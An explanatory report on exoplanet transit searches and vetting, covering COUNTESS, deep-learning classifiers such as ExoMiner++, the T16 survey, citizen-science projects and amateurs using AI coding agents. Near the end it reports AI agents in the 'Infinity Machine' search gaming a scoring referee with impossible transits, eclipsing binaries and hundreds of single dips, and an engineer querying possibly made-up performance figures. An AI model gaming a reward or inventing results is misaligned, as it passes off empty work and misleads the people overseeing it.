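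The program searched for signals with periods of 1 to 100 days, then of 100 to 800 days with a stiffer smoothing curve. The group set the detection limit at 6 sigma and required at least three transits. A vetting program then applied 12 tests for noise and telescope faults and five for eclipsing binaries and similar causes. After that, the group checked the pixels and ran TRICERATOPS on the new signals.

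| Stage | All signals left | New signals left |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 5,227 | not given |
| Tests of the light curve | 153 | 38 |
| Pixel check | 129 | 14 |
| TRICERATOPS | not given | 10 |
| Validation | not given | 2 |

The light-curve tests removed 97 per cent of the signals, but 28 of the 38 new signals that passed (74 per cent) were probably false. In 24 of those 28, the dimming came from somewhere other than the target, and TRICERATOPS rejected the other four.

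Two of those four signals failed narrowly. Both come from the star TIC 229451673, and their false-positive probabilities are 59 and 62 per cent. There is little sign that a neighbouring star causes them. Two signals at one star are rarely both false, so these may still turn out to be planets.

Some of the ten surviving candidates are weak. The original TRICERATOPS rules classify a signal as a likely planet only if the chance of a nearby false positive is below 0.1 per cent. COUNTESS accepted up to 10 per cent at this stage, and its eight unvalidated candidates have values between about 0.2 and 2.6 per cent.

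One of the two validated planets, TIC 237254473 b, has a false-positive probability of 1.39 per cent, which is below the 1.5 per cent limit but above the stricter 1 per cent limit. Its signal-to-noise ratio of 6.5 is also below the 7.1 that Kepler required, although the two surveys may calculate the ratio slightly differently. The other, TIC 219893931 b, had been listed as a community candidate in 2023. Both planets come from light curves with measurements every half hour, and *A systematic validation of hot Neptunes in TESS data* considered TRICERATOPS unreliable for such data.

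Vetting can also remove real planets. COUNTESS recovered 115 of the 159 known planets and candidates in its area. Of the other 44, the search missed 29 and the vetting rejected 15. The program rejected all 32 signals that astronomers already knew to be false, but the group had used those same signals to adjust its limits, so this is weak evidence of how well it would handle new ones.

### Why the 74 per cent doesn't apply to Byrd or Bond

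The 74 per cent in COUNTESS is the share of false signals among 38 that had passed 17 tests of the light curve but had not yet been through the pixel check. With so few signals, the figure is uncertain, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 85 per cent. Byrd's 49 candidates have passed Astra's first checks, and Bond's signals have passed his second agent's checks, but nobody has published what those checks were. If Astra already examined the pixels, the closer comparison would be the 14 COUNTESS signals that reached TRICERATOPS, of which four (29 per cent) were rejected. If Astra ran fewer tests than COUNTESS, the share of false signals among Byrd's candidates could be well above 74 per cent.

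COUNTESS also searched an area that other teams had already searched thoroughly. Those teams had found 115 of its 153 signals, so the 38 new signals did not include the most convincing planets. The 28 false positives are only 18 per cent of all 153 signals. Few people had searched Kepler's background stars before Bond, so more of the easily found planets may remain there. Byrd's 49 may include planets that other teams have already found, which would make his list look better than a list of only new signals.

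The two Kepler signals come from much smaller pixels, so fewer neighbouring stars share each pixel. This should help Bond, since 24 of the 28 COUNTESS rejections involved light from the wrong position. But many of the bonus stars are fainter than the Kepler targets beside them, and a small leak of light from a bright neighbour can overwhelm a faint star's light curve. The only way to determine which effect matters more is to check the pixels around each signal.

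Byrd's stars are mostly fainter than those in COUNTESS, and most have far fewer runs of data. *Two Validated Planets and 179 Candidates* is a closer match to his search, but it doesn't provide a false-positive rate either. It kept even candidates with a calculated false-positive probability of 90 per cent or more, partly because many were possible giant planets, which only a mass measurement could confirm or rule out.

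## Searches of the same archives with trained classifiers

Astronomers were using machine learning to vet Kepler's signals years before general-purpose models could write a search program. They train a classifier on signals whose status they already know, and it then gives each new signal a score between 0 and 1. An ordinary program usually finds the dips first, by box-fitting or a similar method. These projects therefore begin much as Bond's and Byrd's did, but they differ in how they decide which signals to keep.

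### Kepler-90 i

The best-known early result is the eighth planet of the star Kepler-90. Shallue, who worked at Google, and Vanderburg, an astronomer, reported it in *Identifying Exoplanets with Deep Learning* (2017). They used 15,737 Kepler signals from an existing catalogue, which labelled 3,600 as planet candidates, 9,596 as eclipsing binaries and other real events in the sky, and 2,541 as noise or similar. They trained a neural network on 80 per cent of the signals, used 10 per cent to choose its settings and kept the last 10 per cent for a final test.

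The network received only the folded light curve, in two versions. One covered the whole orbit in 2,001 points, enough to show a secondary eclipse. The other covered the dip and its surroundings in 201 points, to show the dip's shape. Shallue and Vanderburg scaled every dip to the same depth, so the network could classify dips only by shape.

A network of this type slides many small filters along the curve. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as a steep drop, and later layers combine the responses into a score. The filters start out random. During training, a computer compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the filters step by step to reduce the average penalty:

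penalty = −ln(score given to the correct answer)

A planet that scores 0.9 adds 0.1 to the penalty, while one that scores 0.01 adds 4.6, so training mostly corrects confident mistakes. The best network took 90 minutes to train on one processor. Shallue and Vanderburg trained ten copies from different random starts and averaged their scores.

The network's classifications matched the labels for 96.0 per cent of the 1,523 test signals, but a program that rejected every signal would have been right about 77 per cent of the time. A more useful result is that 90 per cent of the accepted signals were planets when the score threshold was low enough to keep 95 per cent of the planets. Shallue and Vanderburg also blanked out parts of the light curves to see what the network relied on. A planet's score fell to zero when its transit was removed, and an eclipsing binary's score rose when its secondary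 eclipse was removed. The network had therefore learned to use some of the same evidence as astronomers.

Shallue and Vanderburg then searched 670 stars that already had at least two planets or candidates. Such stars are good places to look because planets in one system tend to orbit in nearly the same plane, and in these systems that plane is edge-on to us. They lowered the detection limit from 7.1 to 5 sigma and found 513 new signals. Searching all of Kepler's stars this way would produce a lot of weak signals to check by eye. The network scored 30 of the 513 above 0.5, nine above 0.8 and four above 0.9. One of the top nine was a known candidate at half its listed period, and another was probably left over from a planet whose transits can come more than a day early or late.

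Shallue and Vanderburg examined the top four themselves and dropped two. A spectrum of Kepler-534 showed faint lines from a second star, which could have caused the dips. The dips of Kepler-647 seemed to deepen by about 13 ppm a year, a possible sign of the kind of detector fault that probably caused KOI 6705.01. For the other two, the validation program vespa gave false-positive probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 per cent, before accounting for the other planets in each system.

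The signal with the 0.5 per cent probability is Kepler-90 i, a planet about 1.3 times as wide as the Earth that orbits in 14.4 days. Its signal strength, 8.7 sigma, was only a little above Kepler's usual detection limit. It is the eighth known planet around Kepler-90, which gives the star as many known planets as the Sun.

Evidence from outside the light curve supports the other planet, Kepler-80 g. Four of the five planets already known around Kepler-80 have orbital periods in a chain of simple ratios. Shallue and Vanderburg calculated six periods at which another planet could extend the chain. The measured period, 14.65 days, agrees with one of them to within 100 seconds, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

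### What the test accuracy didn't show

Shallue and Vanderburg also ran the network on signals the Kepler team had simulated and compared it with the team's Robovetter, which used hand-written rules.

| Simulated signal | Accepted by the network | Accepted by the Robovetter |
|---|---|---|
| Planet crossing the target star | 81.2% | 85.2% |
| Eclipsing binary at the target | 65.2% | 37.4% |
| Dips from a position beside the target | 90.2% | 46.6% |
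| False alarm in an inverted light curve | 3.2% | 0.5% |

The comparison favours the Robovetter, because the Kepler team had tuned it on these simulations and the network had never trained on them. Some of the simulated binaries also lacked the V shape of real ones. But the network's 96 per cent accuracy did not indicate that it would accept nine out of ten signals from beside the target. It had no information about where on the detector the light had dimmed, so it could not have rejected these signals for their position.

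If the network wrongly accepts 3.2 per cent of noise signals, it would accept about 16 from the list of 513 in the search of the 670 stars, where only 30 scored above 0.5. The real number may be lower, since many of the 513 were weaker than the simulated signals and the network tends to give weak signals low scores. Still, a score above 0.5 was not enough to identify a planet.

Bond could run a network like this on his 200-odd signals, because its only input is a light curve. But it can't detect light that leaks in from brighter neighbours, so it would be least reliable on the signals where he most needs help.

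### ExoMiner and its successor

ExoMiner is a neural network from NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Its designers gave it the evidence that experts look for in the reports NASA's software produces for each signal, including the information that Shallue and Vanderburg's network lacked. Astronomers used ExoMiner to validate 370 Kepler planets.

In *ExoMiner++ on TESS with Transfer Learning from Kepler*, Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues (2025) adapted the network to TESS. ExoMiner++ receives the folded light curve, separate averages of the odd and even dips, the part of the orbit where a secondary eclipse might appear, and a sample of individual transits. It also receives the shift in the centre of light, an image of the difference between times in and out of transit, and the properties of the star. A separate branch of the network processes each kind of evidence, and the final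 layers combine the results.

To find out which additions helped, the group trained smaller networks on the light curve plus one new input at a time. A network given only the light curve rejected 74 per cent of signals from eclipsing binaries near the target. Adding the difference image raised this to 82 per cent. Adding data on the spacecraft's thruster firings did not help, probably because NASA's search software already removes most of the dips they cause.

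The most useful addition was the slow brightness changes that searchers normally smooth away. A close companion star stretches its partner, which makes the partner's brightness rise and fall during each orbit, and smoothing removes this clue. With the slow changes included, the score of one eclipsing binary fell from 0.88 to 0.09. Codex and Astra could build the same check into a program if it keeps the changes that smoothing removes from the light curve.

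TESS has fewer signals of known status than Kepler, so Valizadegan and colleagues added Kepler's labelled signals to the training set and tested the network only on TESS data. The added signals slightly raised precision (the share of accepted signals that are planets), from 92.6 to 93.3 per cent, and recall (the share of planets that the network accepts), from 94.5 to 95.1 per cent. A network of the same design reached 97.6 per cent precision and 96.5 per cent recall on Kepler data.

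The group blames the gap on TESS's large pixels, errors in the labels, and false positives that can't be identified from a light curve. In one set of 240 signals, spectra had shown that the transiting object was a star, but ExoMiner++ accepted 55 of them. More training might not help much with these, because small stars can look just like giant planets in a light curve.

### How 7,330 signals became 50 new candidates

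Valizadegan and colleagues then ran ExoMiner++ on 147,567 TESS signals that had no reliable label, and it classified 7,330 as planet candidates. The number of possible new planets is smaller, because NASA's software searches both individual 27-day runs and combinations of runs, so one planet can produce many signals.

Of the 7,330 signals, 6,322 belonged to 1,868 objects already on the TESS project's list. A looser comparison of periods matched another 512 to that list and 69 to candidates from the community. The remaining 427 signals came from 288 sources. The group kept the 91 that had at least three transits and a score above 0.5 from all ten copies of the network. Experts looked at these and accepted 50 as new candidates. They rejected the other 41, mostly because the star was a duplicate or an error in the TESS Input Catalog.

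The network may be more valuable for sorting old candidates than for finding new ones. It kept 1,797 of the TESS project's 2,506 planet candidates, so astronomers can observe those first.

Follow-up observations in 2024 showed that, of 293 signals the group had not used for training, 151 came from planets and 142 were false positives. ExoMiner++ had accepted 147 of the planet signals but also 47 of the false positives, so its precision was 76 per cent, compared with 93 per cent in the original test. These false positives were harder than most of the earlier ones, because astronomers had already listed them as possible candidates. The result is also uncertain, since the 293 signals came from only 72 objects. Still, 76 per cent is probably the better guide to new candidates, which resemble these difficult cases more than the obvious false alarms that fill a training set.

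### A map of the neighbours

Martinho, Valizadegan and colleagues (2026), in *ExoMiner++ 2.0*, extended the network to signals from TESS's full images, which include many fainter stars. They added a map of the stars around each target. Because a neighbour's dip can't exceed its share of the light, the group could set the largest difference in brightness at which a neighbour might be responsible:

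largest magnitude difference = −2.5 × log₁₀(depth)

The limit is about 5.8 magnitudes for a dip of 0.5 per cent and 7.5 for a dip of 0.1 per cent. The map leaves out any star fainter than the limit.

The new version rejected only slightly more signals from nearby stars, 94 per cent compared with 92 per cent for the old one, and its recall for planets fell from 91 to 87 per cent. It had become more likely to reject nearly any signal, instead of better at identifying those from nearby stars. The group suspects that the pixels are too large, that the training set had too few examples of signals from nearby stars, or that the design needs more tuning.

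In the full images, the new version scored 2,831 of 151,616 unlabelled signals above 0.5, including 447 above 0.95 and none above 0.99. Some of these are also repeat detections or known objects.

### The T16 survey

Princeton's T16 project is the closest professional match to Byrd's search. *The T16 Planet Hunt* (Roth, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) searched the first year of TESS data for planets around stars down to the 16th magnitude. The group had 83,717,159 light curves for 54,401,549 stars, because TESS observed many stars in more than one run and each run gave a separate light curve. Some reports mistakenly give 83 million as the number of stars.

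The group used random forests instead of neural networks. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the training data. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a signal, and the trees' combined output is the signal's score. The tests use measurements that other software has already made, such as the strength of the dip at the best period and at two or three times that period. The group began with 53 of these measurements and kept the 30 most useful. Random forests need much less computing than neural networks, which is an advantage with 83 million light curves.

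Roth and colleagues trained one forest on stars of all brightnesses and another on stars fainter than magnitude 14.5. Few planets are known around such faint stars, and only 91 light curves with real candidates were available for the second forest, so the group added 8,517 with artificial transits. In tests on signals held back from training, the faint-star forest recognised 93 per cent of the transits and the general one 87 per cent. The faint-star forest probably scored higher because about 99 per cent of the faint-star transits were artificial, and the group had kept only those that its search program could find. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would recognise real planets around faint stars.

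The group then kept only the strongest signal when signals within two arcminutes of each other had matching periods and times. It required a signal-to-noise ratio above 10, using a measure of noise that includes slow drifts. It also removed objects more than 2.5 times as wide as Jupiter, signals whose dimming was off-centre in the images, and groups of signals that shared a period and timing across one detector. Another forest, trained on about 4,500 signals that the group had sorted by hand, then removed around half of the remaining false positives and about 2 per cent of the transits.

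About 50,000 signals survived, and people looked at all of them. The final list has 11,554 candidates. Of these, 10,091 are new and have repeating dips, 411 are new but show a single dip, and 1,052 were already known. Of the repeating ones, 97.7 per cent would be gas giants.

The group checked its list against known TESS candidates. The project missed 766 (47 per cent) of the 1,629 whose dips were strong enough to pass its limit. The random forests rejected only 57 of the 766, and the later filters and human reviewers removed the rest. Among known candidates whose status astronomers have settled, planets make up 69 per cent of those on the T16 list and 34 per cent of those it missed, which suggests that the project removed false positives more often than planets.

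### One confirmed planet

Roth and colleagues followed up one of their new candidates, TIC 183374187, with a spectrograph on the 6.5-metre Magellan Clay telescope in Chile. Seven radial-velocity measurements showed the star moving back and forth at 74 ± 25 metres a second, with the same 5.06-day period as the dips. The object is a hot Jupiter with 0.56 ± 0.19 times the mass of Jupiter and about 1.25 times its diameter. Its star is about 12 billion years old.

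A 3-sigma measurement of the speed is rather weak. The group uses 5 sigma as the standard when it estimates how much telescope time its other candidates would need. But the measurement only had to rule out a star as the orbiting object, and it does so easily, because even the smallest stars have about 80 times Jupiter's mass and would move TIC 183374187 at around 10 kilometres a second. The group also tried to explain the light curve and the star's colours with eclipsing binaries, either in the background or bound to the target, but a planet fitted clearly better.

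This confirms one planet out of more than 10,000 new candidates, and the group picked it partly because its light curve looked good. Roth and colleagues say that this one confirmation doesn't measure their false-positive rate.

The group suggests screening the rest for eclipsing binaries by measuring each star's velocity twice, to within about 1 kilometre a second. It estimates that all 11,143 repeating candidates would need at least 11 hours of exposure time. If pointing the telescope took five minutes for each of the roughly 22,000 measurements, that would add about 1,860 hours, or more than 230 eight-hour nights. On the same assumption, pointing the telescope for Byrd's 49 candidates would take about eight hours.

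### Why Byrd's list is so much shorter

T16 has about one candidate for every 5,000 stars, nearly 80 times Byrd's rate of one for every 390,000. Planet size could explain most of the difference. Only about 250 of T16's repeating candidates are smaller than gas giants, or one for every 220,000 stars. If Byrd rejected giant candidates because so many turn out to be small stars, his rate would be within a factor of two of T16's rate for smaller candidates. This is only a guess, because the press reports don't give the sizes of his candidates.

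Orbital period could also matter. T16's candidates are most common at periods around 3.5 days, where hot Jupiters are plentiful. Byrd's habitable-zone search would skip such short orbits around all but the smallest stars. If he ran only that search on most of his 19 million stars, he should expect very few candidates.

A stricter detection limit would also shorten the list, but probably not enough by itself. If stars are spread evenly through space and noise depends only on how much light arrives, doubling the limit halves the distance at which a given planet is detectable, which leaves an eighth of the volume. To reduce the number of candidates by a factor of 80, Byrd would have needed a limit more than four times T16's, or over 40 sigma.

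The two projects may also have counted at different stages. T16 had one signal for every 1,100 stars before people reviewed the signals, and one candidate for every 4,700 stars afterwards. Byrd counted his candidates after Astra's checks, which may have been much stricter. His program may also miss most of the planets it should find.

None of this shows which search is better, because the length of a list mixes together two things that matter separately:

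candidates = planets in the data × share found + false positives accepted

The length of a candidate list depends on both how sensitive the search was and how strictly the candidates were vetted. Roth and colleagues warn that they could not inspect every candidate thoroughly and that their list may contain more eclipsing binaries than usual. Even if 99 per cent of their candidates were false, the remaining planets would outnumber Byrd's 49 candidates. But if most of Byrd's 49 were real, an astronomer with a few nights of telescope time would do better with his list.

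Both searches need an injection test to show what share of planets they find. Roth and colleagues did not run one because they expect a full test to take much more computing time than the search itself, which lasted about six months. Testing a random sample of 100,000 light curves, with one artificial planet in each, would take about five hours at the speed of the original search. People made the final selection in that search, so they would also have to vet the artificial signals, mixed in with real ones. Byrd could run a similar test without any vetting by eye if software and Astra did all of his first checks.

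### Trained scores and written programs

The specialists in these projects trained a model to judge signals. Its errors are fairly easy to measure, because the labelled signals needed for training can also be used to test it. The model gives every signal a score, so they can also measure how it performs at a stricter score limit. On labelled signals from TESS's full images, ExoMiner++ 2.0 finds 85 per cent of the planets at a limit of 0.5, with a precision of 92 per cent. At a precision of 95 per cent, it finds only 65 per cent of the planets.

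A classifier learns from labels that record past decisions, including the wrong ones, and does badly with signals unlike those in its training set. Only 8 per cent of the planets and candidates that Shallue and Vanderburg trained their network on had signals weaker than 10 sigma, although many of the planets still hidden in Kepler's data probably have signals that weak.

Bond and Byrd had a general-purpose model turn published methods into software. This approach doesn't require labelled signals, so it suits data that few people have studied, such as the Kepler bonus light curves. Written rules are also easier to question than a neural network's scores. If a program rejects a signal because its odd and even dips differ by 6 sigma, another astronomer can check that number. Finding out why a neural network gave a signal a score of 0.3 takes extra experiments, such as blanking out parts of the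 curve.

Written rules can also be as accurate as a trained network. On Shallue and Vanderburg's own test signals, the Robovetter agreed with the labels 97.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than their network did. But specialists took years to develop the Robovetter, and nobody has shown that Codex or Astra can write equally good rules in a few weeks.

ExoMiner is the easiest of these projects to reproduce, because its code, processed data and scores are public. Retraining it would give slightly different scores, since each copy starts from random values, but averaging ten copies keeps the differences small. T16 is harder to repeat exactly because its final list depends on people's judgments of 50,000 plots. The group has published the plots of its candidates, so others can dispute individual decisions.

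Others could repeat the numerical parts of Bond's and Byrd's searches exactly only if the two published their finished code, settings and lists of stars.

Byrd could also test his checks on the public ExoMiner collection, which has 70,438 labelled signals from TESS's full images, including 1,806 detections of known planets. This would show how many planets the checks reject and how many false positives they accept. He would have to hide the star numbers from Astra because its training data may include the answers. Bond has no comparable collection for the Kepler bonus stars, so he would have to rely mainly on artificial planets and on inverted or scrambled light curves.

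## What amateurs contribute to planet hunting, with and without AI

Amateurs found planets in Kepler's data long before language models could write a search program, and most searched by eye. In Planet Hunters, a project on the citizen-science website Zooniverse, volunteers looked at 30-day stretches of light curves and marked anything that resembled a transit. The project drew 144,466 people from 137 countries over nine years, according to *Planet Hunters TESS II* (Eisner, Barragán and colleagues, 2020). *Planet Hunters. V. A Confirmed Jupiter-Size Planet in the Habitable Zone* (2013) reports the planet in its title and 42 candidates from this work.

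### Looking at light curves

Most search programs need a dip in a star's light to repeat, but a person can spot a single transit, the irregular transits of a planet that orbits two stars, or a dip from a star whose own brightness varies a lot.

The successor project, Planet Hunters TESS, began in December 2018. Volunteers answer only whether they see a transit in a light curve, and each light curve is now shown to 15 people. To reduce bias, the site reveals the star's catalogue number only after the volunteer has answered.

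The project mixes simulated transits into the real data. Volunteers who find them gain weight in the final count, and those who miss them or mark dips that aren't there lose it. If at least four people mark the same dip, it gets a score:

score = total weight of volunteers who marked the dip / total weight of all who saw the light curve

The science team reviews the 500 highest-scoring light curves from each 27-day run. At least three members look at each one, and the team keeps about 5 per cent. They then examine the pixels, the background light and the neighbouring stars, which leaves about three candidates per run. Over TESS's first two years, the team looked at light curves at least 39,000 times to find 90 candidates. Of these, 73 had only one transit, and six had been shown to be false by their spectra by the time Eisner and colleagues published the list. *NotPlaNET* (2024) describes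 a neural network trained on the project's labels to do some of this sorting.

In those two years, 22,341 registered volunteers made most of the 12.6 million classifications. The typical volunteer made 33. About 250 people made more than 10,000 each, which adds up to at least a fifth of the total.

The volunteers recovered 85 per cent of the TESS project's candidates that were more than four times as wide as the Earth, but only about half of those between two and four times as wide. A program that adds up dozens of shallow dips is better suited to finding a planet like the one proposed at KIC 5689121.

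Volunteers also recovered signals that software had rejected. NASA's program had flagged 18 of the 90 candidates, but the TESS project had not put them on its list. Often the program had paired a real transit with a telescope fault, and the pair then failed the test for equal depths. The project has since added 14 of the 18 to its list.

TOI-6692 b, a giant planet on an elongated 130-day orbit, took more than four years to confirm. TESS recorded one transit, in a run that ended on 24 June 2021, and none in five other runs. NASA's software did not flag the planet because the dip did not repeat. A survey for long-period planets spotted it on 7 August 2021, and Planet Hunters TESS found it independently and listed it as a community candidate on 14 October. The TESS project added it to its own list two years later, and *TOI-6692b* (2026) presented it as a planet in January 2026.

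Some volunteers also analyze the data themselves. *KIC 8681125 Possible Unlisted Planet Candidate at Planet Hunters* (2014) describes how a forum member noticed a dip in a Kepler light curve. Experienced members matched it with an earlier dip and worked out that a planet 5.2 times as wide as Earth could cause both. Half of the star's data were missing, so the orbit could last either 615 days or half that.

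The members ruled out the shorter orbit because it didn't fit the star's size, but this argument looks weak. Their fits imply a star about 1.9 times as dense as the Sun for the longer orbit and 0.9 times for the shorter. They put the star's width at 0.87 times the Sun's. If its mass is also 0.87 times the Sun's, its density is about 1.3 times the Sun's, roughly midway between the two. A third transit would show which orbit is right, but the star is 15th magnitude, and the members expected it to be hard to observe from the ground.

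### Timing transits with small telescopes

Other amateurs observe transits with their own telescopes. If a transit prediction is too old, a large telescope can waste hours waiting for the planet. In *Utilizing Small Telescopes Operated by Citizen Scientists for Transiting Exoplanet Follow-up*, Zellem, Pearson and colleagues (2020) call a prediction stale when its error exceeds half the length of the transit. They estimated that without new observations, predictions for 45 per cent of TESS candidates would go stale within a year and 83 per cent within five.

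Exoplanet Watch, a NASA-funded project, collects amateurs' measurements to keep the predictions accurate. Anyone can contribute, and the American Association of Variable Star Observers (AAVSO) hosts the data. Members of the AAVSO's exoplanet section, which has existed since 2015, also help sort TESS candidates. In December 2021 Exoplanet Watch coordinated a worldwide campaign to time a transit of HD 80606 b. *Utilizing a global network of telescopes to update the ephemeris* (2022) used the results to help schedule the James Webb Space Telescope. *Enhancing Exoplanet Ephemerides by Leveraging Professional and Citizen Science Data* (2024) drew on volunteers' observations of 34 transits of another planet, WASP-77 A b, some made with telescopes only 4.5 inches (11 centimetres) across.

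To find out what such a telescope can measure, Zellem and colleagues analyzed 14 transits recorded with a 6-inch (15-centimetre) robotic one. It timed the middle of a transit to within one to eight minutes. It typically measured the depth to within about 0.3 per cent of the star's light, so it works best for giant planets, whose transits are 1 or 2 per cent deep. The group estimated that it could detect 195 of the planets known at the time at 3 sigma. For other planets, several telescopes would have to observe together:

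| Planet | Star's magnitude | Transit depth | 6-inch telescopes needed for 3 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar-8 b | 11.5 | 1.02% | 1 |
| TOI 216.02 | 12.3 | 0.69% | 3 |
| K2-266 b | 11.8 | 0.18% | 29 |
| K2-155 c | 12.8 | 0.17% | 55 |

K2-155 c closely resembles the planet proposed at KIC 5689121. It orbits in 13.85 days, and its transits are nearly as deep. If KIC 5689121 is three magnitudes fainter than K2-155, it provides a sixteenth of the light, and the observation would take nearly 900 small telescopes, or a single telescope about 4.5 metres across with the same total area. So a small telescope can't usefully measure a 0.2 per cent dip on a faint star. But the WASP-South survey, with 20-centimetre optics, recovered a dip of that depth on a bright star of magnitude 9.9.

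An observer can still test a candidate without seeing its transit by checking whether a neighbouring star is an eclipsing binary. Suppose a 15th-magnitude neighbour loses half its light in an eclipse. By Zellem and colleagues' scaling, a 6-inch telescope would measure this dip to within roughly 1.2 per cent, ignoring sky glow, so the eclipse would be obvious if the images separate the two stars. *The Space-Based Time-Domain Revolution in Astrophysics* (2025) describes such checks as routine for TESS candidates and says amateurs contribute to them.

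Volunteers spread around the world can also follow transits that are too long or too rare for one observatory. Science News' *Citizen scientists make cosmic discoveries with a global telescope network* reports that Iván Venzor, in Monterrey, Mexico, was one of about a dozen people who saw a possible Jupiter-sized planet cross its star. According to The Optimist Daily, the network is run by Unistellar, a French maker of small connected telescopes, and has more than 15,000 telescopes. The SETI Institute (2026) counted more than 15,000 observations from the network in 2025, or about one per telescope if both figures are right.

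One group within the network tracks planets whose orbital periods are uncertain from TESS data. In a case NASA reported, astronomers had seen a planet transit only twice, so its orbit could last three years or closer to 100 days. Volunteers across Europe watched for a third transit at a time when only some of the possible periods would produce one. *Giant Outer Transiting Exoplanet Mass (GOT 'EM) Survey. VI* (2025), which confirmed a giant planet first seen in a single TESS transit, lists many Unistellar volunteers among its authors.

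### Writing the software

Amateurs who observe transits also need software to turn images into light curves. In October 2025 an amateur astronomer who works as a software engineer had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write such a program, and described the experience in Ballyhoura Observatory's *My ideas on Generative AI use in Astronomy*. The program uses a few hundred images of one patch of sky to compare a chosen star with others of similar brightness. This removes the effect of thin cloud and other changes in the air, which dim all the stars together. The program doesn't search for unknown planets, since the user has to name the star. Its example plot shows a transit of TrES-3 b, a known planet.

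The engineer's older software took 12 to 15 hours to process one night's images, and Claude Code built the new program in less time than that. A first version worked on the evening of 18 October. The log of about 50 instructions continues until 26 October, with requests for better noise reduction, more speed and fixes for errors. Zellem and colleagues had already released EXOTIC, a free program that does much the same job, so this kind of analysis was already possible without AI. But the AI let the engineer add a published way of combining comparison stars that would have been a struggle to program by hand.

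The engineer argues that AI should write the tools and leave the data alone. As a warning, the post cites an AI-generated image of the Milky Way's central black hole, made from noisy data that astronomers had discarded. The Nobel laureate Reinhard Genzel was sceptical of the image. According to the log, when performance figures appeared in the program's documentation, the engineer asked where they had come from and told Claude Code to remove them if it had made them up.

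Yohann Tschudi, an independent researcher in France, used Claude to help write a search program and published the results in July 2026. *A uniform transit survey of 461 ExoFOP M-dwarf TOI hosts* (Tschudi, 2026) covers TESS data for 461 red dwarfs, each with at least one known planet or candidate. The program found 165 of the 193 known planets in its range, or 85 per cent, and did not reject any of them as a false positive. It also found 13 new candidates up to twice as wide as the Earth. None passed the usual limits for statistical validation, and Tschudi does not call any of them a planet. The code is public, and the paper lists the 28 known planets that the program missed.

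One of Tschudi's tests looks for false periods. Because TESS observes in scattered runs, a search of an irregularly varying star can pick out a period at which a few unrelated dips happen to line up. At each predicted transit, the test shifts the dip in time until it fits best and records the size of the shift. It then repeats this for 200 sets of times unrelated to the signal. A real planet's transits need much smaller shifts than the unrelated sets generally do. For each of the 16 confirmed planets in the trial group, fewer than 10 per cent of the unrelated sets had shifts as small as the planet's. For a false 21.78-day signal at the star TOI-521, 39 per cent had shifts as small as the signal's.

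Harish Ganesan, also an independent researcher, left more of the work to AI agents. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a search of about 17,000 TESS stars for roughly $58 in model fees. The agents proposed signals, and a separate program, the referee, scored them. The agents soon began collecting points without finding planets, by submitting supposed transits in which a star lost 500 to 1,200 per cent of its light, along with about 90 eclipsing binaries. After Ganesan tightened the rules, one agent exploited the lack of a limit on single dips by submitting 240 of them.

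Ganesan rewrote the referee four times. The final version accepted 77 of 109 known planets and candidates and none of 80 invented ones. One new candidate remained, a 0.3 per cent dip in the brightness of the red dwarf G 249-11 every 5.3 days. The period measured in two TESS runs correctly predicted dips in two later runs that the search had not used. Ganesan estimates that noise alone would produce such a match about once in 500 times. This is only moderate evidence, and it is weaker if many signals were tested the same way. A faint neighbour or an eclipsing binary could also cause the dips.

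### More candidates for the same telescopes

When searching takes little effort, people examine stars that nobody has looked at before. Gajjar welcomed this for the Kepler bonus stars, and Roth and colleagues present their 10,091 new candidates as a rich set of targets for later work. *ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars* argues that surveys have become too large for people to inspect every signal, and that human judgment adds biases nobody can measure.

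Follow-up observations limit how quickly planets can be confirmed. *The TESS Grand Unified Hot Jupiter Survey. III. Thirty More Giant Planets* (2025) counted more than 7,000 TESS candidates by July 2025. The archive lists 1,027 confirmed TESS planets, or about 125 for each year since launch. At that rate, confirming another 6,000 would take nearly 50 years. The real backlog is smaller, because many candidates are false and some can be dismissed after one or two observations. However, the T16 list has since more than doubled the number of candidates.

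The press coverage of Bond and Byrd quotes no astronomer who objects to amateur searches for this reason. Whether extra candidates do harm depends on how well astronomers can rank them. Suppose a team can check 100 candidates a year and has 200 to choose from, half of them real. It finds about 50 planets. Now amateurs add 1,000 candidates, of which 5 per cent are real. If the team can't tell the two groups apart and picks at random, it finds only 12 or 13. If it can recognise the weaker group, it ignores most of them and loses only the time it takes to read the list.

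Volunteers can do some of that reading. In the Planet Patrol project, more than 5,600 people checked about 400,000 TESS images in a month, according to *The TESS Triple-9 Catalog II* (2023). Their answers were 95 per cent accurate when checked against scientists' classifications of 198 images. Some of the keenest volunteers later helped vet 999 candidates.

Amateurs' small telescopes can't easily replace large ones because they work best on bright stars. Bond and Byrd searched mostly faint stars, so their candidates will often need the large telescopes that are hardest to book.

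### What an amateur can supply

An amateur can make a candidate more attractive by doing the cheap checks first. Tschudi recommends three before anyone asks for telescope time:

- If the period matches one that astronomers already know, check that the individual transits also come at the predicted times. The false signal at TOI-521 had a period close to that of a real planet that doesn't transit.
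- Look for the signal in data that the search did not use. Two of Tschudi's signals turned up again in TESS runs made after the search data were fixed.
- If someone has already ruled out an eclipsing binary at one period, repeat the check for any other period, using that signal's own transit times.

New TESS data work well for the second check on bright stars, but they would be too noisy for many of Bond's stars. He could instead search half of each Kepler light curve and use the period he finds to predict the transits in the other half. This would guard against chance patterns in the noise, but it would not expose an eclipsing binary.

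The observer also needs the time of the next transit with its margin of error, the expected depth and duration, and a list of neighbouring stars bright enough to cause the dip. For each star, the list should give how deep an eclipse would have to be to produce the dip.
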